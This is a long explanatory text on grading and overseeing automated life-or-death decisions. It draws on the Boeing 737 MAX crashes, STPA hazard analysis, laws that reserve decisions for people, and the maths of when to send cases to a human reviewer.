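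Controllability is a sensible thing to count. If a car slowly loses its power steering on a straight road, most drivers really can stop safely, and treating this like sudden brake failure would waste effort. But the score needs evidence from ordinary drivers who don't know that a failure is coming. It also has to describe drivers as the system will make them. A designer who pictured an alert operator in Uber's test car might have chosen C1 or C2, but for the operator Uber actually had, C3 would have been nearer the truth. (Strictly, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but misjudge the road, which is closer to what happened in Tempe.)

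A designer can guard against this error by grading every decision twice, first assuming that the operator does nothing and then assuming that the operator recovers. If the two grades differ, safety depends on the second assumption, so the higher grade should stand until someone has tested it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Pilots could reverse the stabiliser's movements with the trim switches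 on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and graded that failure as major in normal flight. The fullest account of the grading is *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. It expected them to notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column, and trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would perform the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

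Boeing tested this on pilots in a simulator, but under much easier conditions than a real failure would create. It moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On a real flight, a faulty sensor also triggers the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem presented in the simulator. The NTSB criticised Boeing in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) for never examining how these combined warnings would affect the crew's response.

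The simulator tests also moved the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, the limit in the original design. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Two uncorrected movements of that size would have put the stabiliser in its maximum nose-down position. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the flight crew would fully correct each one before the next.

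Because the failure was graded only as major, Boeing did not have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis or a fault tree for it, and could rely on one sensor. KNKT estimated from the first failure in the MAX fleet that a sensor failed about once in a million hours. That rate was acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one, though an estimate from one event is very rough. Boeing's longer record for all 737s showed 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is roughly one in 10 million hours, which is on the borderline for a hazardous failure, and both rates are far higher than one in a billion.

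On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a recently replaced sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim he had been using. The first officer used too little. By the end he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

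On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. This crew discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

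The three-second assumption was about right for the pilots' first reaction but far too short for diagnosing the problem, an error that a simple test of reaction time could have missed. The Lion Air captain pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, and their captain also responded in two or three seconds. But that crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out what to do and switch off the electric trim.

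MCAS was also harder to diagnose because the pilots had never heard of it. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, arguing that the system worked in the background and crews would not normally encounter it.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should use that grade, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. The chief project engineer who approved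 MCAS told the committee's staff that he had not known about the slow response, the single sensor or the repeated activations. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsh, but these points come from Boeing's documents and an interview with the engineer.

The FAA's guidance on how long pilots take to recognise a failure and react to it also had a weak basis. An international team of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies to support it, so Boeing could follow the rules and still rely on an unjustified reaction time.

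Boeing already had a safer design. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the warnings they might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted makers of other large aircraft to do the same, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its certification rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit tools that show a crew which problem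 to deal with first, and then to require aircraft to have them. FAA (2021), a review of the redesigned aircraft, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

### Looking for unsafe commands

A sensor failed in both MAX crashes, but accidents can also happen when every part works as its designer intended, as with the duplicate-call error. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents by examining how control over a dangerous process could fail. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the standard guide, sets out four steps.

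The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the ambulance service, a hazard would be "a person with a life-threatening condition has no crew assigned". "The operator is distracted" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard. The handbook suggests grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

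Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the ambulance service, the tool can close a call, and the dispatcher can send a crew. The diagram would show that the dispatcher receives no information about closed calls.

Then they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways. Applied to "mark as duplicate call", they produce these entries:

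| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it is dangerous | The tool links calls about two different patients |
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The tool fails to link two calls about one patient, so a second crew goes to the same door while someone else waits |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool closes the call before the caller has given a flat number |
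| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The link stays in place after the first crew leaves, and a new emergency at that address joins the finished incident |

A link that lasts too long could be just as deadly as a link between two patients, and it is easier to miss.

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because few commands are always unsafe. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of an operator who opens a train's doors while the train is moving. The same command is safe when the train is standing at a platform. An analyst can therefore list the possible circumstances and check the command against each one.

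Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur. Thomas notes that accidents often happen when the person or system in control has a wrong picture of the process. The MAX's flight computer had a wrong reading for the angle of attack, and its pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In the tower block, the dispatcher's screen shows one patient when there are two.

The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts not to assume that operators will perform as expected or that automation will not confuse them. That advice contradicts the reasoning behind Boeing's grade. Analysts applying STPA to MCAS would have had to consider both a nose-down command at a normal angle of attack and one that kept recurring, without first estimating how likely either was. Analysts can use STPA before release or on a system already in use, though *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025)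 recommends starting early to avoid expensive repairs.

STPA doesn't set a maximum failure rate, and it can produce a very long list of dangerous decisions. Analysts can rank these by the losses they lead to, but they still need a grading rule. A sensible approach is to use STPA to find the dangerous decisions, grade them by the worst credible outcome, and count human recovery as a safeguard only where someone has tested it.

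### What nobody thinks to list

People can only list dangers they can imagine, though a structured method helps somewhat. JASA (2025), a Japanese industry association for embedded systems, advises analysts to write down every logically possible unsafe command before asking whether it could really happen. They may drop absurd ones later, but should record why. JASA argues that working through a template is less likely to leave large gaps than looking at a diagram and trying to think of accidents. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement of how many dangers each approach finds.

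In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Attendees at a meeting a week later decided that no redesign was needed. Lack of imagination was therefore not Boeing's main problem. A decision register would have kept those questions open until someone answered them with a test, but only if the person in charge of the register could delay the release.

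Outside reviewers are useful because they have less invested in the design and may not share its assumptions. After the crashes, the FAA decided it needed an independent team of aircraft safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate the new MCAS, according to the agency's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). But reviewers depend on what the designer shows them. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system, and it did not update all its safety documents when it increased the stabiliser movement. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. Reviewers should therefore have access to the working system and its users, as well as the paperwork.

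Front-line staff know about the awkward cases that designers never see. A call-taker could explain that people in tower blocks often give the name of the building and forget the flat number. The nurses in Arkansas could have described what losing ten hours of care would do to a bedridden patient. Staff are less help with failures specific to new software, because they have not used it yet.

Near-miss records can reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, but only if the reports contain the right facts. After the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash, the captain reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. He left out the stick shaker, the use of the cut-out switches and the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The duty manager thought it was a routine fault. The report had also gone to the safety department outside office hours, and nobody there was due to process it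 until the next day, by which time the aircraft had crashed. If the captain had been asked specifically whether the crew had trouble controlling the aircraft or had switched anything off, his answers might have prompted a different response.

Without waiting for a near miss, the ambulance service could search a year of its call records for pairs of calls that came from the same address within an hour, and check how many involved different patients. Running the tool on those pairs would show how many of the second calls it would have closed, even if nobody had thought of the tower block beforehand.

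Even with all of these methods, deployers will miss some dangers. They can limit the damage by treating any output missing from the register as critical until someone has graded it.

### A protocol for deciding what not to automate

Grading by harm leaves out some slower drawbacks of automation, such as the loss of staff who could do the work by hand. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a protocol for weighing these drawbacks before an organisation commits to automation. They work at the Santander AI Lab, part of a banking group, and designed the protocol for financial services.

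A role has to pass five gates in order. Automation must first cut costs by at least 15 percent. The role then receives four scores between 0 and 1, each of which must stay below 0.70:

| Gate | What the score measures | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Loss of judgement that is hard to write down or replace | People keep the role |
| Resilience | Loss of the ability to cope when systems fail | People keep the role |
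| Regulation | Risk that the law requires, or will require, human oversight | Software acts and a person supervises |
| Trust | Damage to relationships with customers and staff | Software assists and a person decides |

A role that fails the cost test also stays with people. A role that passes every gate still gets human supervision if the weighted average of its four scores is 0.60 or more, which catches roles with several moderate risks.

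The protocol includes useful questions that a list of dangerous outputs could miss. In one example, a company keeps the people who respond when its computer systems break down, even though their job is fairly easy to document. The job gets a resilience score of 0.82 because there is no manual fallback, the company can tolerate only an hour's interruption, and five other systems depend on the work. An ambulance service should assess its call-takers in the same way, because if the tool does all the sorting for five years, nobody may be able to take over when it fails.

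The protocol also adds up the automated steps in a process and issues a warning when software does at least 80 percent of the work, measured by time, unless regulation requires a person at some point. That exception is too broad for critical decisions, since the legally required person may not have the time or information to stop an error.

For life-or-death decisions, the main weakness is that the severity of an error counts for so little. Severity affects only the know-how score, and raising it from "low" (0.25) to "critical" (1) adds about 0.16 to that score after weighting and rescaling. A well-documented task that a new employee can learn immediately can never score more than 0.30 at that gate, however many people an error would kill. Marking duplicate calls is close to being such a task.

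The regulation gate includes a measure of consequences, but much of that measure's weight goes to whether the task involves a credit decision. An ambulance decision that directly affects callers and uses their health data would score only 0.44 out of 1 on it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that other industries would have to recalibrate the protocol. For an ambulance service, new weights would be enough only if a lethal outcome could by itself make a task fail a gate, because otherwise good documentation and short training can still offset that outcome.

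There is also no evidence yet that the protocol leads to better decisions. Experts within the lab set its weights and thresholds by agreement, and the published examples are simplified roles. The outcomes of those examples stay the same when the thresholds rise by 14 percent, which shows that they are fairly stable but not that they are right. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results. No one has measured whether two analysts assessing the same role would fill in the 40 input fields the same way.

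After grading the individual decisions, a deployer could still use the protocol as a second check. This might reveal a reason to keep people in a role whose decisions are all graded serious or minor. But a low score on the protocol should never override a critical grade in the register.

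## Decisions the law reserves for a person

Designers and deployers choose the grades in a decision register. In some fields, though, a government has already sorted decisions by what is at stake and specified the role a person must play. Governments sort them by scoring the system, listing fields and products, assessing how heavily people rely on the output, or naming the decision itself. Of the six rules described here, only two ever require a person to make the decision.

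### Canada's scoring system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the federal government's systems into four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). At Levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers tools that only assist an officer, so a department can't avoid the rules by keeping someone in the process.

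That wording predates an amendment of 24 June 2025. The draft amendment, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a person to make the final decision at the top two levels and let people override the software at the lower two. The government's outline of the final changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, covers transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. Nothing in it suggests that the human role was weakened.

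A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire, the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 65 questions about risk carry 169 points, and the percentage scored sets the level:

| Score | Level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 percent | I | Software |
| 26 to 50 percent | II | Software |
| 51 to 75 percent | III | A person |
| 76 to 100 percent | IV | A person |

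Questions about the impact on people and the environment are worth up to 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. The type of decision is worth up to 8 more. A system that scored all 60 points for impact and decision type, but none elsewhere, would reach 36 percent, or Level II, even if its errors could kill people. A real system would score points elsewhere, and about 27 of the remaining 109 would raise it to Level III. But whether a person must decide would then depend on matters such as the security classification of the data.

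Departments can also lower the score by taking precautions such as consultation, audit trails and privacy measures. These precautions earn up to 77 points, and a department that gets at least 80 percent of them takes 15 percent off its risk score. A system with 98 risk points would drop from 58 percent to 49, and software could then make the final decision. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. It would be safer to assume the worst until someone finds out the answer.

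From Level II up, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting the groups a system affects where possible, which could bring in the kind of knowledge Arkansas's nurses had.

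### The EU's high-risk fields and products

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, sorting emergency calls, and assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so the list would cover both the hypothetical ambulance tool and VioGén. The Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product.

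Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

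Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is when software identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, in which case two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not cover decisions about a patient's place in the queue for an ambulance.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III fields and 2 August 2028 for products.

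Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. A private ambulance company could therefore buy a sorting tool in 2029 that had never complied with Article 14, provided the model was on sale before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

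### Relying on a score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

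A deployer could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the refusal.

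The same reasoning fits many of the rankings and ratings that kill people indirectly, such as VioGén's, which police almost always kept. (Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule.)

Human review therefore matters in two ways: it helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and the deployer may also have to provide it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, makes this point about the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance on meaningful intervention, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

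A similar test applies to US federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office document usually known as M-25-21, classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, among other things, health, safety or access to government services. A system that meets this test is high-impact even if a human supervises it.

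The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including moving vehicles, diagnosing patients, detecting weapons and allocating care under public insurance. An agency that disagrees must explain why in writing. For every high-impact use, the agency must test the system before release, have someone who did not help develop the system review the impact assessment, and have a named person sign to accept the remaining risk. It must also train operators and provide "suitable" human oversight. The agency has to include a fail-safe only when practicable and offer an appeal to a person only when appropriate.

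Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance with these requirements, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet them. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Small pilot programmes are exempt under certain conditions, including the chief AI officer's approval. A wrong diagnosis is just as dangerous to a patient in a pilot, so a deployer should run the checks even when exempt.

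### Medical denials and the use of force

Since January 2025, California has barred health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. State regulators of health plans and insurance enforce the rule and can inspect the software.

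Software may still approve care by itself. That makes sense where a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money and a mistaken denial can kill the patient. It is also useful that the rule covers delay, which can do as much harm as a refusal. But the rule sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so a clinician could approve a long list of proposed denials with little thought. It also doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, which are governed by federal law.

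The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in advance, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so the directive doesn't require someone to approve every shot, though people often read it that way.

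Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use in the field. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles comes close to fitting that description. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and trained operators.

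### The rules compared

| Rule | What puts a decision in the class | What the person must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A score of 51 percent or more | Make the final decision | Expert reviewers, the head of the department and, at Level IV, the Treasury Board |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A listed field, or a product that needs an independent safety assessment | Oversee the system, with the power to override and stop it | The designer itself in most listed fields, independent bodies for many products, and national authorities |
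| GDPR Article 22 | A significant effect on someone, and no meaningful human part in the decision | Intervene when the affected person asks, in many cases | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint |
| M-25-21 | Output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Provide suitable oversight, and hear appeals when appropriate | A reviewer within the agency, its chief AI officer and the White House budget office |
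| California's rule | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Make the decision, as a qualified clinician | State health-plan and insurance regulators |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon with autonomous functions | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Senior defence officials, unless the weapon is exempt |

### Three test cases

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a health chatbot on his phone whether he needs an ambulance, and it tells him to rest. Almost none of the rules cover this case. Canada's directive and M-25-21 apply only to government use, although M-25-21 would require a federal veterans' hospital to treat the same chatbot as high-impact if it offered it to patients for diagnosis. California regulates insurers' decisions about care, not general advice. Article 22 fits poorly because the man makes the decision himself, even if he relies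 on the chatbot's answer as heavily as a bank relies on a credit score.

Under the AI Act, whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends largely on what its designer says it is for. A chatbot sold as a diagnostic tool will probably be a medical device and fall into the high-risk class from August 2028. The same software sold as a source of general information may stay outside that class, even though people with chest pain will ask it the same question.

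The second case is a feature that steers and brakes a family car while the driver supervises. The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle-safety law, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Lawmakers expect to add equivalent requirements to vehicle law "in due course" but have not set a date. M-25-21 covers the feature only if a federal agency uses it. Article 22 gives pedestrians little protection, because they can't contest the car's decision to keep driving before it hits them.

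Reserving the decision for a person could also make this feature more dangerous. Uber held back its car's emergency braking for a second, partly because it expected the operator to act. Under M-25-21, a safety mechanism that must act immediately need not wait for human approval, but the agency must still determine who oversees it and who is accountable.

Most of the rules are a much better fit for the third case, a tool that cuts a disabled person's home care. The AI Act lists public benefits, M-25-21 lists the allocation of care under public insurance, and Article 22 applies if officials draw strongly on the tool's result. Canada's directive would cover a federal benefit of this kind, but would allow the software to decide alone at a score of 50 percent or less.

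Several of these rules might not have covered the Arkansas algorithm. M-25-21 does not apply to state agencies, and its definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people, which may exclude a flowchart that sorts people into care categories. The AI Act's definition has a similar gap. Canada's definition includes rules-based systems, and Article 22 applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not anyone calls it AI. This broader coverage suits the purpose better, because losing a carer does the same harm whichever kind of software caused it.

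### A critical decision inside an ordinary product

The AI Act's high-risk category can miss a life-or-death decision, such as marking an emergency call as a duplicate. Under the Act, a system in a listed field is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of the Act's examples of such a task is detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. A company selling a separate module to detect duplicate emergency calls might well conclude that the module qualifies for this exemption. The tower block example shows why it should not, but the company makes the first assessment itself. It must document its reasoning and register the system, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to register.

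If the module is part of a larger tool that also sets urgency bands, the whole tool is high-risk. The ambulance service might then train its dispatchers to question the bands, give them an override button, and consider its oversight complete, even though nobody is reviewing the closed calls.

The amended Act has a similar problem with safety components. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience. The distinction is sensible, but a designer can't apply it without first working out what happens when each output is wrong.

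M-25-21 comes closer to grading individual decisions. It applies to the functions that use AI rather than to the whole information system, and it tells agencies to examine the specific output. It also treats software's background tasks and unreported inaction as possible sources of risk, but an agency still has to notice that the function exists.

A hospital's spam filter, for instance, is not on any of these lists. But if it quarantines a laboratory's email about a dangerously high potassium level, the patient's heart may stop before anyone checks the folder. The hospital should grade that output as critical in its register, however the law classifies the product. A simple remedy may be for the laboratory to telephone the ward whenever nobody acknowledges an urgent result within a few minutes.

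## Setting the rule that sends a case to a person

The laboratory's telephone call about an unacknowledged result is a simple trigger. Every critical decision in the register needs a trigger, and the designer has to choose what sets it off and how easily. People die if it goes off too rarely, but if it goes off too often, false alarms fill the reviewer's day and she learns to expect them.

### What can set off a handover

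Fixed rules are the easiest triggers to understand, because staff can read one and predict its effect. The ambulance service in the earlier example could require a person to confirm before the sorting tool closes any call, because closing is hard to undo. It could also send a call to a clinician whenever the notes contain a danger sign such as "not breathing", or whenever the call falls outside the tool's operating limits, the conditions for which its designer built and tested it. A fixed rule applies however confident the software is, but it covers only dangers that someone has already named. A woman who says her husband is "snoring funny" may be describing the gasps of a cardiac arrest, and a list of danger words could easily miss that.

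Many models also give a confidence score with each answer, and a deployer can send every case below a cut-off to a person. This catches borderline cases that nobody thought to list, and it takes very little work to add. It works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers with a score of 90 percent are right. A deployer can check calibration on past cases, but not for kinds of case that are missing from the records.

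Running two models and sending a case to a person when they disagree can catch a mistake that one model makes with high confidence. This only works if the models fail in different ways, and models trained on the same records often make the same mistakes. The Patriot crews who confirmed each other's mistake in 2003 had the same problem.

The person affected can also ask for a human. She often knows something the record doesn't contain. The caller on the ninth floor knows no crew has come, and people in Arkansas knew at once that their hours were too few. But she has to know that software has made a decision and be able to reach someone. An unconscious patient can't ask, so a critical decision should never depend on this trigger alone.

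### When a review is worth its cost

A deployer can work out how readily to send cases by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a case is critical, meaning here that the patient will come to grave harm if the system's output stands. Let *h* be the chance that a reviewer catches such a case, *M* the cost of a miss and *R* the cost of a review. The expected costs are:

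- without review: *pM*
- with review: *R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M*

The second is smaller when *R* < *phM*, so the deployer should send the case when

*p* > *R* / (*hM*)

With *R* = 1, *M* = 1,000 and *h* = 0.9, the threshold is 1/900, or about 0.0011. A call that the software rates as 99.8 percent certain to be harmless would still go to a person. Most people would probably set the threshold much higher if they chose it by intuition.

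Even this threshold may be too high. If one unit is a three-minute review, *M* = 1,000 equates a missed cardiac arrest with 50 hours of a reviewer's time, and few people would value a life so little. Raising *M* to 100,000 lowers the threshold to one in 90,000. The service would then have to review nearly every call, but it would run out of reviewers first. *R* must then include the harm to the next patient while the reviewer is busy, which may be much greater than the reviewer's wages. The formula is therefore most useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ. Once that number is fixed, they should start with the calls where a review is likely to prevent the most harm.

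A review that fails the test may pass if it is made shorter. At the rates assumed earlier, one duplicate marking in 200 is wrong, and one in twenty of those leaves a dying patient without help, so *p* is one in 4,000. That is below the threshold of one in 900 for a three-minute review at *M* = 1,000, so the review would not be justified. Asking the caller which flat he is in takes perhaps 30 seconds. If the question is as good at catching the mistake, the threshold falls to one in 5,400 and the service should ask it every time.

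The reviewer's skill matters just as much. If she catches only one critical case in ten, the threshold rises to 0.01, and the service would send her fewer calls because sending them does little good. At Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so *h* was close to zero and no threshold would have helped.

### How many alerts a reviewer would face

Suppose that 20 of the ambulance service's 2,000 daily calls are cardiac arrests, and that the tool flags possible arrests for a clinician to review. Its sensitivity, the share of real arrests it flags, is 95 percent. Its specificity, the share of other calls it does not flag, is 90 percent. The tool would then flag 19 real arrests and 198 other calls each day, so only about one flag in eleven would be a real arrest.

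The clinicians complain, and a manager raises the cut-off. Specificity improves to 95 percent, but sensitivity falls to 85 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests flagged | 19 | 17 |
| False flags | 198 | 99 |
| Total flags | 217 | 116 |
| Review time, at three minutes each | About 11 hours | About 6 hours |
| Arrests the tool fails to flag | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that an unflagged call is an arrest | 1 in 1,783 | 1 in 628 |

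The manager has saved about five hours a day and halved the false alarms, but the tool also misses two more arrests a day, or about 730 a year. Those two arrests are among the 101 calls that no longer get a flag, so about one in 50 of those calls is critical, far above the threshold of one in 900. Even the average unflagged call now has a chance of being critical that exceeds the threshold, so by its own figures the service should be reviewing every call the tool clears.

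That calculation assumes the clinicians are equally alert at both settings, which may be wrong. If they catch 90 percent of the arrests among 116 flags but only 75 percent among 217, they find about 15 a day at the new setting and 14 at the old one, and the manager was right. The service can test this by slipping recordings of past arrests into the queue at each setting and counting how many the clinicians recognise.

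The workload also varies from hour to hour. The first setting produces an average of about nine flags an hour, or 27 minutes of work, which one clinician can manage. On a night with three times as many calls, she would fall behind, and a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for her. The service could send a crew as soon as the flag appears and let her call the crew back if the flag is false.

### Methods for learning when to defer

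*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed software that may refuse to answer, an arrangement now called the reject option. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, the software should answer only when its best answer has at least a 90 percent chance of being right. No other rule produces fewer errors for the same number of refusals, if the probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the software can refuse easy cases and answer dangerous ones. The rule given earlier in this section applies the same reasoning where some errors are much worse than others and the reviewer also makes mistakes.

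Chow's rule also doesn't account for who receives the case. A tool might be right on 80 percent of chest-pain calls and 90 percent of calls about rashes, while the nurse is right on 75 percent and 99 percent. A plain confidence cut-off would send her the chest pain, where she does worse than the tool. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) addresses this with a method called learning to defer. The designer trains the model on past cases that include the true outcome and the expert's decision, so it can learn where this expert does better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, trained along with the others.

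The method fails when the expert no longer performs as she did in the training data. A new nurse may have different strengths, and the same nurse may do worse at the end of a night or after a year in which the tool has handled all the easy calls. The designer also needs records of decisions the nurse made before she could see the tool's suggestions, since her later decisions may partly reflect them.

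Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The designer takes past calls that the model did not train on and scores each one by how badly the true answer fitted the model's output, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. She then sets a cutoff that 95 percent of those scores fall at or below. For each new call, the software keeps every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. If "cardiac arrest" is in the set, the call goes to a person.

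The set will contain the truth at least 95 percent of the time on average, however poor the model is. This holds only if the new calls are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that they all come from the same mix and their order carries no information. An epidemic or a new script for call-takers can break the guarantee.

The average can also mislead. Arrests make up only 1 percent of calls, so the sets could leave out every arrest and still be right 99 percent of the time. The designer can avoid this by calibrating on arrests alone, but a useful 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19 past arrests, and a 99.9 percent guarantee needs at least 999, which this service would collect in about 50 days.

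### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

The most dangerous case for all these methods is one that is new to the model but still gets a high-confidence answer. Ordinary training doesn't make a model's confidence drop when a case is new. If nearly everyone who snored in the old recordings was drunk or asleep, the tool may give the man who is "snoring funny" a 99.9 percent chance of being fine. A confidence cut-off will not send his call to a person, and neither will a second model trained on the same recordings. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe the same difficulty in business software, where wrong answers can look exactly like correct ones.

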